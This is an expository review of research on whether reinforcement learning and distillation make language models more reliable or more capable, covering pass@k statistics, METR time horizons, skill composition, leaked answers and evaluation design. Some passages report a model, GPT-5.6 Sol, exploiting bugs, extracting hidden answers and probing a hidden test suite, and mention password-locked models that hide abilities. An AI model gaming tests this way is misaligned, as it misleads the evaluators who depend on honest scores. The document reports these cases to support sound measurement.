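Wu and colleagues' largest budget was 16,384 attempts, which would very probably all fail on the twenty-step task. A 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3.1 million attempts. If training raised each step's success rate to 0.9, the model would solve the task about one time in eight. This improvement would count as sharpening only under a definition that no tester could apply in practice.

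The 22.6% of problems that became solvable could include some that reflect improved reliability and others that reflect expanded capability. A run of 128 failures fits a success rate of one in 400 and a success rate of one in a million about equally well. Several thousand attempts per problem would have distinguished the two rates.

The untrained model can solve even the twenty-step task if someone can check each step before the model goes on to the next. It then needs two tries per step on average, or about 40 single-step tries in all. For the five-step task, with a 0.3 chance of success per step, it needs about 17. Whether training added the capability therefore depends on the budget and on whether the tester lets the base model use such checks. Comparing the trained model with a checked base model is fair when software can verify each step. The comparison is much less useful when nobody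 can tell a good intermediate step from a bad one until the end.

### When steps affect one another

The formula p^n assumes that steps succeed or fail independently. Wang and colleagues make this assumption, but real tasks depart from it in several ways.

Problems differ in difficulty, so errors cluster in the harder ones. Suppose a model's success rate per step is 95% on half the problems and 5% on the rest, which averages to 50%. Raising that average to the twentieth power gives a one-in-a-million chance of solving a twenty-step problem. The model would actually solve about 18% of them, nearly all from the easier half. As with pass^k, the success rate has to be calculated for each problem before averaging across problems.

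*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, describes this kind of clustering in a software agent based on GPT-5. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, and an agent with an even chance of success on every attempt would get six identical results on only 3% of tasks. Something about the task, such as one step the agent can't do, evidently determines many of the outcomes. If the agent almost never succeeds at a step, more attempts don't help, and neither does making the other steps more reliable.

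Agents can also notice mistakes and correct them. Let r be the probability that the model notices a wrong step and tries it again. If each new try is independent of the last, the step eventually comes out right with probability

s = p / (1 − r(1 − p))

because the model either succeeds at once, with probability p, or fails, notices, and is back where it started. With p = 0.5 and no error-checking, a twenty-step task succeeds once in a million attempts. If the model notices half of its errors, s is 67% and the task succeeds about once in 3,300 attempts. If it notices 90% of them, s is 91% and the task succeeds 15% of the time. Training that taught a model only to check its work could thus make long tasks solvable without improving its first try at any step. The formula is optimistic where the cause of the error persists, because a model that has misunderstood a rule will often make the same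 mistake again.

Other effects lower the success rate below the product of the individual steps' success rates. A step in the middle of a long task can be harder than the same step alone, because the model has to find the right earlier result in its own text and may build on one that is wrong. When Wang and colleagues tested steps separately, they removed that difficulty by supplying the correct earlier result each time.

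### Learning to combine skills

Multiplying step success rates also takes for granted that the model knows which steps to take and in what order. A better approximation includes that as a factor of its own:

success on the task ≈ chance of choosing the right steps × product of the step success rates

If the first factor is close to zero, more reliable steps barely help. Researchers have therefore asked whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has.

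In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) found on synthetic problems that reinforcement learning could teach models to combine skills they already had, and they count the combination as a new skill. The title refers to using the output of one function as the input of another. For example, if f reverses a word and g doubles its last letter, then g(f("cat")) is "tacc". A model may be able to do each alone and still fail at the combination.

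*Composition-RL* (2026) applies the idea to ordinary reasoning problems. Each training problem joins two existing problems so that the model needs the answer to the first to solve the second, and each test problem joins three. The last two columns below show the success rate per part that would produce each score if the score were just the parts' success rates multiplied together.

| Model size | Three-part problems, ordinary training | Three-part problems, two-part training | Implied rate per part, ordinary | Implied rate per part, two-part |
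|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% | 74% | 89% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% | 77% | 90% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% | 89% | 93% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% | 84% | 92% |

The gains are large, and the models had never trained on three-part problems. But a moderate improvement on the separate parts could account for all of these gains. *Composition-RL* also reports gains on standard tests, so the parts probably did become more reliable. Researchers can show that a model has learned to combine the parts only if it now does better on combinations than its success rates on the parts predict.

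Two other studies found that combining skills is an obstacle. *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on pairs of mathematical skills, with separate problems for each skill and none that needed both. The models often exceeded 69% accuracy on the separate skills. If two skills at 69% combined automatically, a model would solve about 48% of the problems that need both. But in almost all cases, models that had mastered both skills failed when a solution had to combine them. The exceptions were pairs of conceptually close skills.

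*Select and Improve* (2026) identifies a condition under which models do learn to combine operations. The researchers gave models chains of arithmetic problems in a finite field (a number system with finitely many elements), with each result feeding into the next problem. All the models had learned the separate operations through supervised fine-tuning, and for some, the fine-tuning data also included chains of two problems. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five then produced substantial improvement in the models that had already seen chains and none in the others. The researchers note that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

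Wang and colleagues' models needed no examples of chains, probably in part because their test problems spell out the whole plan, such as a string of five operations. A model that can already follow instructions then only needs to repeat an operation it knows. In *OMEGA*, the model has to work out how the two skills fit together. But the prompts in *Select and Improve* also spelled out the chain, so this can't be the full explanation. The data the models were trained on before reinforcement learning also seems to matter.

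How hard a problem is for a model depends on the shape of the solution as well as the number of steps and their reliability. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studies Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Both (2 + 3) × (4 + 5) = 45 and 2 + 3 × (4 + 5) = 29 take three operations, but the first has two halves that can be worked out separately, while the second has to be worked out from the inside, one operation at a time. Models learned shallow, balanced solutions like the first before deep, one-sided ones, and they continued to struggle when the nested part was on the right. They also solved puzzles with more numbers than in training and with solution shapes they hadn't seen, so they were reusing parts of earlier solutions.

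*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on separate skills may not be enough for tasks that combine them, while practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills. This gives developers a reason to include combined tasks in training. For evaluators, good scores on every component skill are only weak evidence that a model can do a task that combines them.

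### Measuring the length of tasks a model can do

The steps in a real software project are hard to count, so METR measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model has a 50% chance of succeeding, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the predicted chance is 80%. Both horizons refer to the human's working time, not the model's, which is usually several times shorter.

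METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) justified the approach by observing that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the single steps. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR times skilled contractors on most of them and relies on estimates for the rest. It then fits a curve to each model's results. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's 50% horizon, the curve is

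success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the t at which (t/h)^β equals 1/4, which gives h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these figures from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
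| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

Newer models can finish longer tasks. METR published an update with longer tasks on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

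### What the gap between 50% and 80% shows

The step model predicts how large the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons should be. If every hour of human work contained the same number of independent, equally reliable steps, the success rate on a task of length t would be 0.5^(t/h), where h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon would be log 0.8 / log 0.5 = 0.32 of the 50% horizon, so the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon would be 3.1 for every AI model. All the ratios in the table are higher. For Claude Opus 4.6, the step model predicts an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, but METR's figure is 70 minutes.

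This is partly because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, as the GPT-5 results show. A model fails some short tasks because they contain something it can't do, and completes some long ones because they happen to suit it, so success declines more gradually with length than the step model predicts. The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for the models hardly changed between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours.

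The fitted curve further widens the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. METR (2026) found that a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten the whole curve. When METR counted every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had only improved. This lowered the ratio between the horizons from about 10 to between 4 and 5. Errors in the human completion times probably widen the gap too.

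A curve with the same steepness for every model predicted results on held-out tasks better than fitting the steepness separately for each model, so differences between models in the ratio deserve little weight. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro's low ratio is not good evidence that it is more consistent than Opus 4.6.

A model with a 50% horizon of a full working day may succeed four times in five only on tasks of an hour or two, which matters when deciding what to delegate. That success rate is an average over tasks, so it doesn't show whether the model fails the same tasks every time. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a single broken task could distort the result. The formula would put Mythos Preview's 99% horizon at about three minutes. The data fall far short of supporting that estimate, but it illustrates how quickly the horizon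 shrinks as the required success rate rises.

A longer horizon doesn't show whether a model has gained reliability or new skills. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, which means the whole curve has moved toward longer tasks. Take a model with β = 0.8 whose 50% horizon doubles from five hours to ten. Its success rate on one-hour tasks rises from 78% to 86%, which looks like sharpening. Its success rate on ten-hour tasks rises from 36% to 50%, which counts as expansion if the threshold is set at 50%. More reliable steps could produce both changes, but so could better planning or error recovery.

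Time horizon estimates have wide margins of error. For Opus 4.6, METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Cheating can affect the estimates more than either of these sources of uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it exploited bugs and extracted hidden answers more often than any public model METR had run on its standard agent software. According to Metavert, the model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if those runs counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR does not consider either figure robust.

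Everyday work appears to be harder for agents than METR's self-contained tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, extrapolates METR's trend to an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026, and calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which would therefore be about 12 minutes. Together, the two OpenAI figures suggest that the gap between what an agent can do often and what it can do dependably is at least as wide in practice as on the benchmark. However, some delegated tasks may be vague or impossible, which would lower success rates at every length and shorten the 80% horizon most.

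## Evidence that training brings new tasks within reach

Experiments that compare a model before and after one kind of training give better evidence of new skills than a longer time horizon, which can't show whether the model has gained any. They are especially useful when they test tasks that the earlier version failed many times. Distillation is the natural place to start because a stronger model can supply solutions that the weaker one would almost never write.

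### Learning from a stronger model

Yue and colleagues tested a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and found that it outperformed its base model at every number of attempts. This is good evidence of expanded capability, because a lead that came only from greater reliability would shrink as the number of attempts grew.

Distillation doesn't always have this effect. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, point out that a teacher's solutions contain two things a student could learn. One is a way of reasoning, such as breaking a problem into parts and checking each result. The other is mathematics that the student doesn't know. To separate them, they compared three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model:

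- The base model had no distillation.
- DeepSeek's distilled model had trained on as many as 800,000 responses from DeepSeek-R1.
- The "reasoning-only" model had trained on solutions by a stronger model, QwQ-32B, but only to problems that the base model could already solve. The base model first attempted 7,500 problems 256 times each. The researchers threw out every problem it never solved and used up to four correct teacher solutions for each of the rest.

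On AIME 2025, DeepSeek's model solved 70.0% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 56.7% for the base model. The difference is only four problems out of 30, but the base model's score did not rise when it had 512 attempts. DeepSeek released its model in January 2025, a month before the competition, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation.

The reasoning-only model scored 68% on MATH-500, compared with 60% for the base model, but the base model overtook it as the number of attempts grew. The reasoning-only model improved mainly on problems that the base model already solved fairly often. Of the 18 problems that the base model solved between one and four times in 256 attempts, the reasoning-only model never solved seven, while DeepSeek's model never solved two. Training on a stronger model's work can therefore produce the same pattern as RLVR.

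In the conference version, *RLVR vs. Distillation*, Kim and colleagues conjecture that distillation raises coverage only when it introduces new knowledge. The experiment fits this, but the two distilled models also differed in other ways. One was trained on up to 800,000 responses and the other on at most 30,000. They had different teachers, and the reasoning-only model never saw a solution to a problem that the base model couldn't solve. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

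New knowledge is also hard to define. A teacher might solve a familiar problem with a theorem the student has never used, so even the reasoning-only model may have learned some new mathematics. A cleaner test would keep the teacher and the number of solutions the same, and vary only whether the base model could already solve the problems.

A model can also learn better solutions to problems it could already solve. When Kim and colleagues trained the base model on its own correct solutions, its accuracy on new problems rose only from 62.6% to 63.4%. When they instead used solutions from an RLVR-trained version of the model, accuracy rose to 74.2%, almost matching the RLVR model's 74.8%. They conclude that RLVR produced good solutions that were missing from the base model's output.

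"Missing" may be too strong, since the training used at most eight of the base model's solutions per problem, and the better ones may just have been rare. But the two sets of solutions clearly differed in quality. Coverage doesn't measure this difference because it only counts solved problems, and the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts was nearly the same before and after RLVR (97.2% and 97.0%).

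### Adding a few solutions to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning gets no signal from a problem on which every attempt fails, and a teacher can fill that gap. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a small number of teacher solutions for this purpose. Each round of their method has three steps:

1. The model attempts each training problem up to 256 times, and the researchers sort the problems by how many attempts the first success took.
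2. They choose 20 to 43 problems near the edge of what the model can solve. Some took it more than 32 attempts, and others it didn't solve in 256. A teacher model writes a solution to each, and the model trains on those solutions.
3. The model then trains with GRPO on a range of problems that is as hard as possible while still including enough that it sometimes solves.

The next round starts by testing the improved model again, so the chosen problems get harder as the model does. Cai and colleagues ran three rounds on five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and tested them on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500. On average, pass@256 was 9.8 percentage points above the base models, while ordinary RLVR changed it by −0.5 points. Averaging the three benchmarks for each model gives these changes:

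| Model | Change in pass@256, ordinary RLVR | Change in pass@256, with teacher solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +1.2 | +8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −5.0 | +10.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +14.1 | +17.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −15.0 | +7.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | +2.0 | +5.8 |

The average of −0.5 for ordinary RLVR combines large changes in both directions. Qwen3-8B gained 14.1 points without any teacher, and Llama lost 15.0. Two of the three benchmarks have 30 problems each, so one problem on either moves a model's average by about one point.

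The teacher's share of the 9.8 points is hard to determine. Cai and colleagues didn't train a version on the teacher's solutions alone, which would have shown what the reinforcement learning added. The comparison with ordinary RLVR doesn't isolate the teacher either, because the new method also changes which problems the model practises on. That can matter by itself, since Zhou's protected version of GRPO raised pass@256 by 3.9 points over the base model just by treating hard problems differently.

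The teacher's solutions may also have brought out abilities that the models already had. Each model saw between 60 and 103 solutions over the three rounds. In the experiments with password-locked models, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of a hidden ability.

The starting scores suggest that the tests did miss some existing ability. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from a later version of DeepSeek-R1, solved only 10.0% of AIME 2025 problems within 256 attempts before Cai and colleagues trained it. Kim and colleagues measured 70.0% on the same competition, with the same number of attempts, for a distilled model less than a fifth of its size. The prompt or a limit on answer length may have lowered the larger model's score. If so, part of its later gain came from recovering an ability it already had.

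Cai and colleagues also count individual problems. Across the five models, there were 538 cases in which a base model failed to solve a test problem in 256 attempts, and training made 226 of them solvable. Since 350 cases were unsolved after training, 38 of these must have been solved before training. These counts need confirmation because they don't all match the percentages. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the percentages imply 53 unsolved problems before training and 42 afterwards, while the counts are 86 and 38.

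The results on the training problems are weaker evidence. For the three Qwen models, 142 of 262 previously unsolved problems became solvable, but the teacher had written solutions to 160 problems that the models couldn't solve at the time. The models may have seen solutions to many of the 142.

### Reinforcement learning without a teacher

*KARL*, a project by the software company Databricks, used reinforcement learning to train an agent that searches large collections of documents. The researchers trained one version on biomedical questions, where an answer can earn partial credit, so they measured max@k, the highest score among k attempts, in place of pass@k. Each of three rounds of training raised max@k at every k they tested, up to 16. After the third round, a single attempt scored as well as the best of eight attempts by the base model.

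Another version practised on BrowseComp-Plus, where the agent has to find the one person, place or thing that meets several conditions. The researchers ran 16 attempts per question before and after training:

- Of the questions that the base model never solved, 37.2% became partly solved, meaning that some attempts succeeded and others failed.
- Of those it partly solved, 33.3% became solved on every attempt.
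- Of those it always solved, 6.4% dropped to partly solved and none to unsolved.

The researchers had removed the never-solved questions from the training set, so any improvement on them must have carried over from other questions. But 16 attempts are too few to show that the base model can't solve a question. A model that solves a question 5% of the time will fail all 16 attempts 44% of the time, so the base model would probably have solved some of the "unsolved" questions if the researchers had run it again. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, base models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up. The result is good evidence of expansion within a budget of 16 attempts, but the base model could still overtake the trained one with a larger budget.

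A further test showed which part of the agent's work had improved. Long searches produce more text than the model can handle at once, so the agent has to summarise its progress along the way. The researchers let one model do the searching and another write the summaries:

| Model that searches | Base model summarises | Trained model summarises |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Trained model | 0.46 | 0.57 |

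Most of the gain came from better summaries. Changing only the model that writes them raised the score by 10 points, while changing only the model that searches raised it by two. Every long search depends on these summaries, so improving them may have been enough to let the agent solve some of the previously unsolved questions.

*KARL* also tested distillation by training a specialist agent for each of the two tasks, then training the original model on the specialists' searches. Combining more parallel attempts into one answer raised the distilled model's score on the two practised tasks from 69.1 to 75.3, but barely changed its score on four unfamiliar tasks (59.4 to 59.6). The agent trained directly with reinforcement learning did improve on the unfamiliar tasks, from 59.6 with three parallel attempts to 63.0 with twenty. The specialists started from the same base model as the distilled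 model, so they had little outside knowledge to pass on. The distilled model's weak results on unfamiliar tasks fit Kim and colleagues' conjecture.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) started from a much lower success rate. They turned Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about building factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry, into a small programming language. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept only tapes that contain a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles. By the rule of three, those 12,800 failures put its average success rate below about 0.023%.

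They tried three ways of rewarding the model during training:

- When they rewarded only programs that passed every test, the model made no progress because it had no successes to reinforce.
- When they rewarded the share of tests passed, the model improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct.
- When they began with partial credit and then switched to rewarding only full passes, less than 1% of programs were fully correct for about 450 steps. The rate then shot up to nearly 100%.

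The trained model solved all 100 test puzzles. At the default 768 attempts per step, it had made about 350,000 attempts in the second phase before the jump. Anyone who stopped the run at step 400 would have concluded that the training had failed.

This is the clearest case of expansion through reinforcement learning alone. The success rate rose from below 0.023% to nearly 100%, which crosses any commonly used budget or threshold. No teacher wrote solutions for the model, although partial credit gave it more information than a pass-or-fail reward would have. A better prompt might have brought out some of this ability before training, so showing expansion under Harding and Sharadin's definition would also require a search for prompts. The result is still strong evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning can't take a model beyond what its base version could do.

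### How far a new skill carries over

The Manufactoria model passed its test on new puzzles of the kind it had practised. Generalisation means success on tasks that differ from those in training, and they can differ by a little or a lot. *OMEGA* tests three kinds of change beyond a new instance of the same problem. Its examples show how the four differ:

- **New instances:** a model that has practised finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers gets a different pair of numbers.
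- **Harder instances:** a model that has practised counting the rectangles in an eight-sided figure gets a twelve-sided one.
- **New combinations:** a model that has practised finding greatest common divisors and, separately, the roots of polynomials has to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.
- **New methods:** a model that has practised counting words case by case gets a problem for which that is hopelessly slow.

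One example of the last kind comes from counting the words of length n that can be made from three letters, with n − 1 copies of each. Working through the cases takes longer as n grows. It is much quicker to count all 3^n possible words and subtract the three that use the same letter n times, which gives 3^n − 3.

*OMEGA* has 40 problem templates from six areas of mathematics. A program fills in each template and computes the answer, so the researchers can choose the difficulty and the skills required. For each experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 1,000 problems and then tested it on a matching set that differed in either difficulty or the skills required.

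Training on easier problems had mixed effects on harder ones. The base model solved 30% of logic puzzles. Training on the two easiest levels raised accuracy by 61 percentage points on new puzzles at those levels and by 53 points on harder ones. In geometry, accuracy rose by 31 points at the trained levels but only 8 points on harder problems. For greatest common divisors, training on the first four levels left accuracy on the fifth unchanged at 3%. Accuracy on new combinations improved little, as the previous section described.

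Accuracy improved least on problems that required a new method, where it usually stayed close to zero. It rose by 10 points in one of the seven groups, but when the researchers read the solutions, they found that the model was still using the old method, which happened to work on the simpler problems. On problems about the rank of a matrix, training raised accuracy by 56 points on the familiar type but lowered it from 70% to 40% on those that needed a new approach. Rewarding a familiar method can evidently make a model less likely to try another, even one it was already using successfully.

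Sun and colleagues later ran similar tests with programs that simulate bouncing balls. The models combined practised skills more successfully than in *OMEGA*, but they again did worst on problems that needed a new method. Both studies used small models and narrow training sets, so larger models with broader training may do better.

The Qwen models that Dragoi and colleagues trained with several types of reinforcement learning show how reliable these gains can be. The training covered five of *OMEGA*'s problem types, and the test problems lay outside its range:

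| Model | Average success rate | Success rate of at least 20% | Success rate of at least 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| After GRPO | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| After KL-Cov | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |

The last two columns give Cover@0.2 and Cover@0.8. KL-Cov is a training method that limits how much the probabilities of certain tokens change, so that the model keeps trying different approaches.

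GRPO raised Cover@0.2 by 7.7 points, so at least 7.7% of the problems must have gone from a success rate below 20% to one of 20% or more. It also raised Cover@0.8 by 10.9 points, but sharpening could account for that whole increase, because the base model already had success rates between 20% and 80% on 13.8% of the problems.

The evidence for KL-Cov is stronger. Cover@0.8 rose by 22.2 points, and problems that started between the 20% and 80% thresholds can account for at most 13.8 of those points. So at least 8.4% of the problems went from a success rate below 20% to one of 80% or more. The figures don't show how far below 20% those problems started, so the base model may have solved many of them occasionally. Even so, the training made the model usable on these problems for someone who needs dependable answers.

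Training on some skills can also improve a related one. Dragoi and colleagues trained the same Qwen model to solve simple equations and multiply polynomials, then tested it on integrals. GRPO raised accuracy from 49.7% to 59.7%, but a method that gave extra reward to unlikely correct answers lowered it to 44.0%.

### Leaked answers

A model that has memorised the answers to a test can look more capable than it is, because a verifier that checks only the final answer can't distinguish memory from reasoning. Suppose a model can solve 40 of 100 problems and has memorised the answers to another 20. It scores 60%, the same as a model that can solve 60 of them. On new versions of the problems, its score would fall to 40%.

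Leaked answers can distort a comparison in either direction. If they were in the pretraining data, the base model may occasionally recall them, which raises its pass@k at large k. RLVR can then make the model recall them more often, so training appears to sharpen a reasoning skill that the model doesn't have. If the answers were only in the later training data, perhaps in a teacher's solutions, the base model can't recall them, and the trained model's success looks like expanded capability.

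Researchers can check the training data they add for overlap with the benchmark. The *KARL* team used an agent to write new training questions, some of which could have resembled benchmark questions. For each of 600 benchmark questions, the team retrieved the ten most similar new ones, used a language model to identify any paraphrases, and removed them. This check doesn't detect benchmark questions that were already in the base model's pretraining data.

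Generated tasks help with that problem. Dragoi and colleagues chose *OMEGA* and Reasoning Gym, another collection of generated problems, because popular mathematics tests may have leaked. A model is unlikely to have memorised the answer to a question that a program has just created. It may still have memorised the method, since textbooks explain how to find a greatest common divisor. Applying a memorised method is a real ability, but a success then doesn't show that the model worked out the method during the training under study.

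Sun and colleagues went further by inventing the programming language as well as the puzzles, so the pretraining data could not have contained a program in that language. Solutions to the original game existed only as pictures on old websites, and the researchers didn't reuse its levels. These controls make the test narrow, and a model may also learn a shortcut that works for every problem from one template but for no others, so tests on harder instances and new combinations are still useful.

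### Tasks with no published answer

An open problem protects even better against leaked answers, because there is no known answer to leak. Once somebody publishes a solution, a later model may succeed just because it was trained on that solution.

Solving an open problem shows coverage more than reliability. A correct proof settles the problem even if the system failed a thousand times first. A count of solved problems doesn't show how many attempts each one took, or how many other problems the system tried without success.

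A system can also produce a new result with a familiar method. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* (2026) describes TTT-Discover, which continues to train a model on the problem it is trying to solve. It produced code for part of the protein-structure program AlphaFold that ran over 15% better than the best human versions. The engineers who had set the task called its strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". The code was new, so it could not have been leaked to the model, but the advance came from carrying out a known approach more skilfully.

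*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) points out that most tests of AI research use narrow tasks with easily checked results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) instead gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to judge the work. With six days and thousands of dollars of computing, the agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, but open-ended questions are plausibly harder for a system that relies on many attempts. Software can pick out the one good attempt from many bad ones when it only has to measure how fast code runs, but an agent working on an open-ended question has to judge for itself which of its ideas are worth pursuing.

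Both the successes and the failures come from whole systems, which can differ in their pretraining, later training, tools, number of attempts and human help. To find out whether one round of reinforcement learning made a particular result possible, researchers would have to give the model from just before that round the same tools, budget and guidance. If the earlier model also achieved the result, that round can't have brought it within reach.

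## Designing an evaluation that separates the two

An evaluation can separate sharpening from expansion if it records how often each model succeeds at each task and gives the base model a fair chance to succeed. Suppose a company wants to know what RLVR changed in its coding model. The company has the versions from before and after training, 400 test tasks with unit tests, and 100 separate tasks for choosing prompts and settings.

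The evaluators should first write down what they will count as expansion. In this design, a task counts as expansion if the base model never solves it in 256 attempts and the trained model solves it in at least 10% of attempts. If the evaluators chose these figures after seeing the results, they could pick whichever pair supported the conclusion they wanted.

### Giving both models the same chance

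Both models get the same 400 tasks and the same tools. Half the tasks are new examples from families the training covered, such as sorting and text processing. The other half come from families the company kept out of training, such as scheduling. The evaluators report the two halves separately, because a gain only on the families covered in training may come from a shortcut that doesn't work on other families.

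The same unit tests grade both models' programs. Evaluators should also read a sample of the programs that pass, especially on tasks that only the trained model solves, because a model that has learned to exploit the tests can look just like one that has learned a new skill. For example, in METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate submissions to uncover information about a hidden test suite. Evaluators should decide in advance whether to count such cases as failures. METR believes that prompts can affect how often a model cheats, which is a reason to give both models the same rules even if their prompts differ in other ways.

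Giving both models the same number of attempts may not give them the same budget. If the trained model writes answers four times as long, 64 of its attempts cost as much as 256 by the base model. On a task it solves 0.5% of the time, the base model has a 27% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts and a 72% chance in 256. Evaluators can compare success rates from different numbers of attempts, but for coverage they should give both models the same amount of money or computing. In this section's example, attempts by the two models cost about the same, so each model gets 256 per task.

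Sampling settings need tuning for each model. Zhou tested every model at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 95%, but those settings may suit some models better than others. Chen and colleagues found with Codex that the best temperature also depends on the number of attempts. The evaluators can use the 100 spare tasks to find a good setting for each model and keep it fixed during the test.

The base model also needs a real attempt at elicitation, with worked examples, different prompts, tools and perhaps some light fine-tuning on the answer format. Spending two weeks on the trained model's prompt and an afternoon on the base model's would bias the comparison. Evaluators should report how much fine-tuning they allowed, since enough of it would teach the base model the skill they are testing.

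Evaluators should choose prompts on the spare tasks too. Suppose 20 prompts are equally good, and each gives the model a 30% chance of success on every task. If evaluators ran each prompt once on 100 tasks and kept the highest score, it would average about 39%. The extra nine points would be due to luck and would disappear on new tasks.

For each task and each model, the evaluators then record the number of attempts, the number of successes and the cost. Anyone with these counts can calculate pass@k, pass^k or Cover@τ, and apply a different threshold from the company's. To draw a conclusion about the training method, rather than this one trained model, evaluators would also need several training runs, because the same method can produce different models.

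### What a zero can rule out

If a model fails every attempt at a task, the rule of three gives the highest plausible success rate. The table uses the exact version, 1 − 0.05^(1/n) for n failures.

| Attempts, all failures | Success rates up to this remain possible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 256 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The company's test can therefore show that a task's success rate was probably below 1.2%, but not that it was zero.

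The 95% applies to one task at a time. If the base model had a true success rate of 1.2% on each of 100 tasks, about five of them would still show no success in 256 attempts. Combining tasks gives a tighter limit, but only on their average success rate. If the model fails all 256 attempts on each of 100 tasks, the 25,600 failures put that average below about 0.012%. One of those tasks could still have a rate of 1.2% if the other 99 were at zero.

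A single success gives little information either. One success in 256 attempts is compatible with any success rate from about 0.01% to 2.2%, so the rate may not have changed when a task goes from no successes to one after training. If the two models have the same success rate and make the same number of attempts, each success is equally likely to come from either. The chance that six successes all come from the same model is about 3%, and the chance for five is about 6%. On one task, the trained model therefore needs at least six successes against none for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. With 400 tasks, a few will reach that threshold by chance.

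### Runs and tasks as separate sources of error

More attempts give a better estimate of how a model does on the tasks in the test. They don't show how it would do on other tasks of the same kind, which is usually what the company wants to know. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources of error with this formula:

variance of the average success rate = v/M + q/(M × N)

M is the number of tasks, N is the number of runs per task, and v is the variance of the true success rates across tasks. q is the average across tasks of p(1 − p), the variance of a single pass-or-fail result on a task with true success rate p. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression. More runs per task shrink only the second term, while more tasks shrink both.

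They illustrate the formula with a simulation of 20 tasks and 20 runs per task, with success rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The average success rate was 48%. Treating the 400 results as 400 separate tasks would give a standard error of 2.5 percentage points and a 95% margin of error of about five points either way. The correct standard error is 7.3 points, which makes the margin about 14 points. By the formula, doubling the number of runs per task would reduce the standard error by only about 2%, while doubling the number of tasks would reduce it by 29%.

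An evaluation needs thousands of attempts at a particular task to support a claim that the base model can't do it, and many tasks to support a claim about how much training helps with a type of work.

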